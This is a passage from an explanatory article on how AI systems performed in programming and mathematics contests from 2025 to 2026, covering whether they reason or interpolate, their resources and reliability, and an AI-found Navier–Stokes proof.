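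Nelson and Klin can both be right, since Nelson was judging the performance and Klin its implications for other work. But Le's claim is true only if the systems worked out their answers instead of retrieving them, can do so again, and have a skill that is useful outside contests.

### Known techniques on new problems

Some programmers who debated the result online concluded that a language model solves contest problems by interpolating between solutions from its training data. One argued that competition problems are hardly new, because they are all variations on familiar themes such as finding paths.

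Heng-Tze Cheng, who wrote Google's announcement with Hanzhao Lin, called competitive programming "the ultimate thinking game" because it requires new approaches and can't be done from memory.

Problem C gives some support to each side. Gemini used standard techniques, but it had to work out for itself that they applied to a new problem. Good students do much the same, so if Gemini's solution counts as interpolation, most of what a human gold medallist does counts too, and the term doesn't distinguish Gemini's work from theirs.

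Even a perfect score in Baku could not have shown that a system can discover a method nobody knows, because the judges have a solution to every problem before the contest starts. Contestants also know that each problem can be solved with a fairly short program, which researchers can't assume about their own problems.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a study by olympiad medallists that appeared three months before the finals, gave the sceptics stronger support. It found that the leading models of the time solved none of the hard problems that human experts can solve, according to the summary in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026). The medallists attributed the models' good scores to precise coding and the use of tools rather than superior reasoning.

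The Baku results soon made the first of those findings out of date, since OpenAI solved even C and G, the two problems that defeated nearly all the students. The second is harder to dismiss. Gemini failed to solve the easier Problem B, and AI performance was still uneven a year later. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* also tested GPT-5.5 on tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school pupils. The model's standing against the human contestants changed sharply from task to task, while the average contestant's score barely changed. GPT-5.5 had only one attempt at a time and no feedback, so the unevenness is more informative than the scores.

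Ordinary versions of the models were also much weaker than the systems Google and OpenAI ran in September. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from informatics olympiads held between 2023 and 2025. Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and the best one counted. GPT-5 fully solved 63% of the problems and outscored 82% of the human contestants on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 44% and outscored 72%.

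Zou and colleagues found that the models' scores had little connection to a problem's age or familiarity, which is evidence against plain memorisation. They also found the models weak at dynamic programming, the technique central to Problem C, because it calls for creative observation. Gemini made that kind of observation in Baku, probably helped by more computing power and specialised training.

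The Baku systems reasoned in the sense that they found and combined the right techniques for problems they had not seen. This took more than looking up an answer, though it did not amount to discovery.

### Contests since Baku

No AI system has yet had a second live attempt at an ICPC World Finals. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave 15–20 November 2026 as the dates of the next Finals, but ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027. For now, the best evidence on whether the Baku result was a one-off comes from other contests.

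The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 was a harder test, with a stronger field than the students in Baku. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a system in an exhibition match in the algorithmic division. The system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved problems C or E.

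The course of that match is better evidence about reasoning than the score. After two hours the system had failed several times at D and E, both unusually hard even for AtCoder. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI's model in the 2025 heuristic final, observed that the AI used to either find a solution quickly or be completely helpless, and that this was no longer so. Gemini's run in Baku was closer to the older pattern, with a fast start and no problems solved in the last two hours.

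In August 2026, Nvidia's system scored 535.4 out of 600 points on the problems from that year's IOI in Tashkent, above the 361.12 required for gold. Ficek and colleagues ran it during the contest, before the problems were released publicly. The best of the nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

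IOI contestants work alone on three problems in each of two five-hour sessions. They can earn partial credit for solving easier versions of a problem, and they may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Nvidia's system had the same time and submission limits and no internet access.

The system used a version of Ultra-CC, the larger of Nvidia's two contest models, which the team had trained on worked solutions from another model, GLM-5.2. It also used the GenCorrect procedure, which feeds the results of each round of submissions into the next. The team had only one live attempt and designed the run to produce as many programs as possible:

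- To save time, the team stored the model's numbers at lower precision. On the 2025 IOI problems, this cut the average score of a single program from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points, but the model wrote 3.7 times as fast.
- The first four rounds followed the usual procedure, with 200 programs and ten submissions per problem.
- In the fifth round it wrote 1,000 programs per problem. The model also wrote code to produce 100 test inputs and a script to score the results. The system ran the programs on those inputs and submitted the ten that scored best.

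That comes to up to 1,800 programs for each problem, of which the judges saw at most 50. The run used as many as 760 Nvidia GB300 chips. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as equal in time and submission limits but not in resources. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings.

Nvidia also repeated the test after the contest, running the standard GenCorrect procedure five times on the same problems. Neither Google nor OpenAI has reported doing this for Baku. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. Even the worst run was far above the gold threshold, but it fell three points short of Xu's score. The system therefore reliably reaches gold-medal standard and usually, but not always, beats the best human.

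The results of the smaller model, Nano-CC, show how much of this depends on repeated attempts. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and uses about 3 billion at a time, while Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. Ficek and colleagues tested both on the 2025 IOI problems, where gold required 438.3 points.

| Model | Average score with one program per problem | Average score after five rounds |
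|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC before contest training | 130 | Not reported |
| Nano-CC | 291 | 468 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 502 |

Both trained models score well below the gold threshold with one program per problem, but above it with 50 submissions and feedback. The larger model's lead also grows from 13 points to 34 because it uses the feedback better. These tests came after the 2025 contest, so they are weaker evidence than the live run in 2026.

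Two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported that their AI systems got full marks on the problems from the 2026 mathematical olympiad, according to Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Since several companies have succeeded in several contests, luck is a poor explanation for Gemini's result in Baku.

These wins don't show that the 2025 systems could have done the same. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, said during the AtCoder final that OpenAI could not have solved most of the contest's problems six months earlier. Six months earlier was January 2026, four months after the World Finals in Baku. The winning model was comparable to GPT-5.6, a later generation than the GPT-5 that competed there.

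### Problems that take longer than an afternoon

Klin's remark about half a year of thought was a fair objection in 2025, when the evidence came from contests lasting a few hours. A year later, AI had solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

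About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent. A person working full-time for half a year works about 1,000 hours. Agents don't think at a human pace, so the hours are not equivalent, but a problem that needs many hours of work no longer has to take a long time to solve.

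The proof also rebuts part of the interpolation argument, because nobody had a solution for the agents to recover. There is a dispute over how much of the idea was theirs, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves for the approach, but not the correctness of the proof, which a computer has checked in Lean.

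Little of this credit belongs to the systems that ran in Baku. OpenAI used an internal model that was a year newer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had no reported part in the proof. But both achievements used a method in which many agents search for an answer that a computer can check. Le was right that this approach would work beyond contests, at least in mathematics. Neither the proof nor the 2026 contests tested it on drug or chip design.

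Another Nvidia project shows why a reliable check matters. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that wrote proofs in ordinary language for the 2026 mathematical olympiad, with an AI model judging them during the search. It scored 30 points out of 42, one more than gold required. The official graders gave it only one point out of seven on each of Problems 3 and 6. Yet the AI judge had credited both failed proofs, and a separate panel of similar AI models later made the same mistake. In a programming contest, hidden tests would reject a faulty program even if an AI judge had accepted it.

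AtCoder's heuristic division sets open-ended tasks that have a clear measure of success and are closer to practical engineering than ICPC problems. According to Understanding AI, the organisers chose a task for the two-day 2026 final that they thought would favour humans, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match its score. That result is better evidence against Klin's view than another win in an algorithmic contest would be, although the contest still supplied a precise task and an automatic score.

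### Reliability and ordinary software work

A contest measures the best a system can do, but much practical work needs every step to be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites Gemini's ICPC result as an example of progress on hard tasks, then measures how often leading models fail on easy ones.

One test of AI models has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

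Small error rates accumulate over long tasks. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 89% chance (0.97⁴) of getting four answers in a row right, and a 54% chance of getting twenty. An agent that has to complete twenty steps without a mistake would therefore fail almost half the time, unless it could notice and correct its errors.

Programming agents can often do that by running their code, and 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* involved visual perception, which matters little in most programming, so the test is only indirect evidence about software. It also didn't measure the systems from Baku. But it does show that the same generation of models can achieve a gold-medal-level result and still make simple mistakes.

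Russell's point about accuracy also depends on the quality of the tests. The ICPC's judges write tests to catch programs that are wrong or too slow, and weaker tests let many of those programs through. In one earlier collection of problems, Zou and colleagues put the share of wrongly accepted solutions at nearly half, even with more than 200 extra tests per problem. A company that asks AI for a new feature may have few tests, or none that cover the feature, and then has to find the mistakes some other way.

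Software engineers also have to work out what a customer wants, fit new code into a large existing program and keep it running for years. A contest team receives a complete specification and can forget its program once the judges accept it. Klin's doubt still applies to those engineering tasks, which neither the 2026 contests nor the Navier–Stokes proof tested. Understanding AI said the AtCoder finals were probably the last where humans had a realistic chance against the top models, but that human programmers were not obsolete, "at least not yet".
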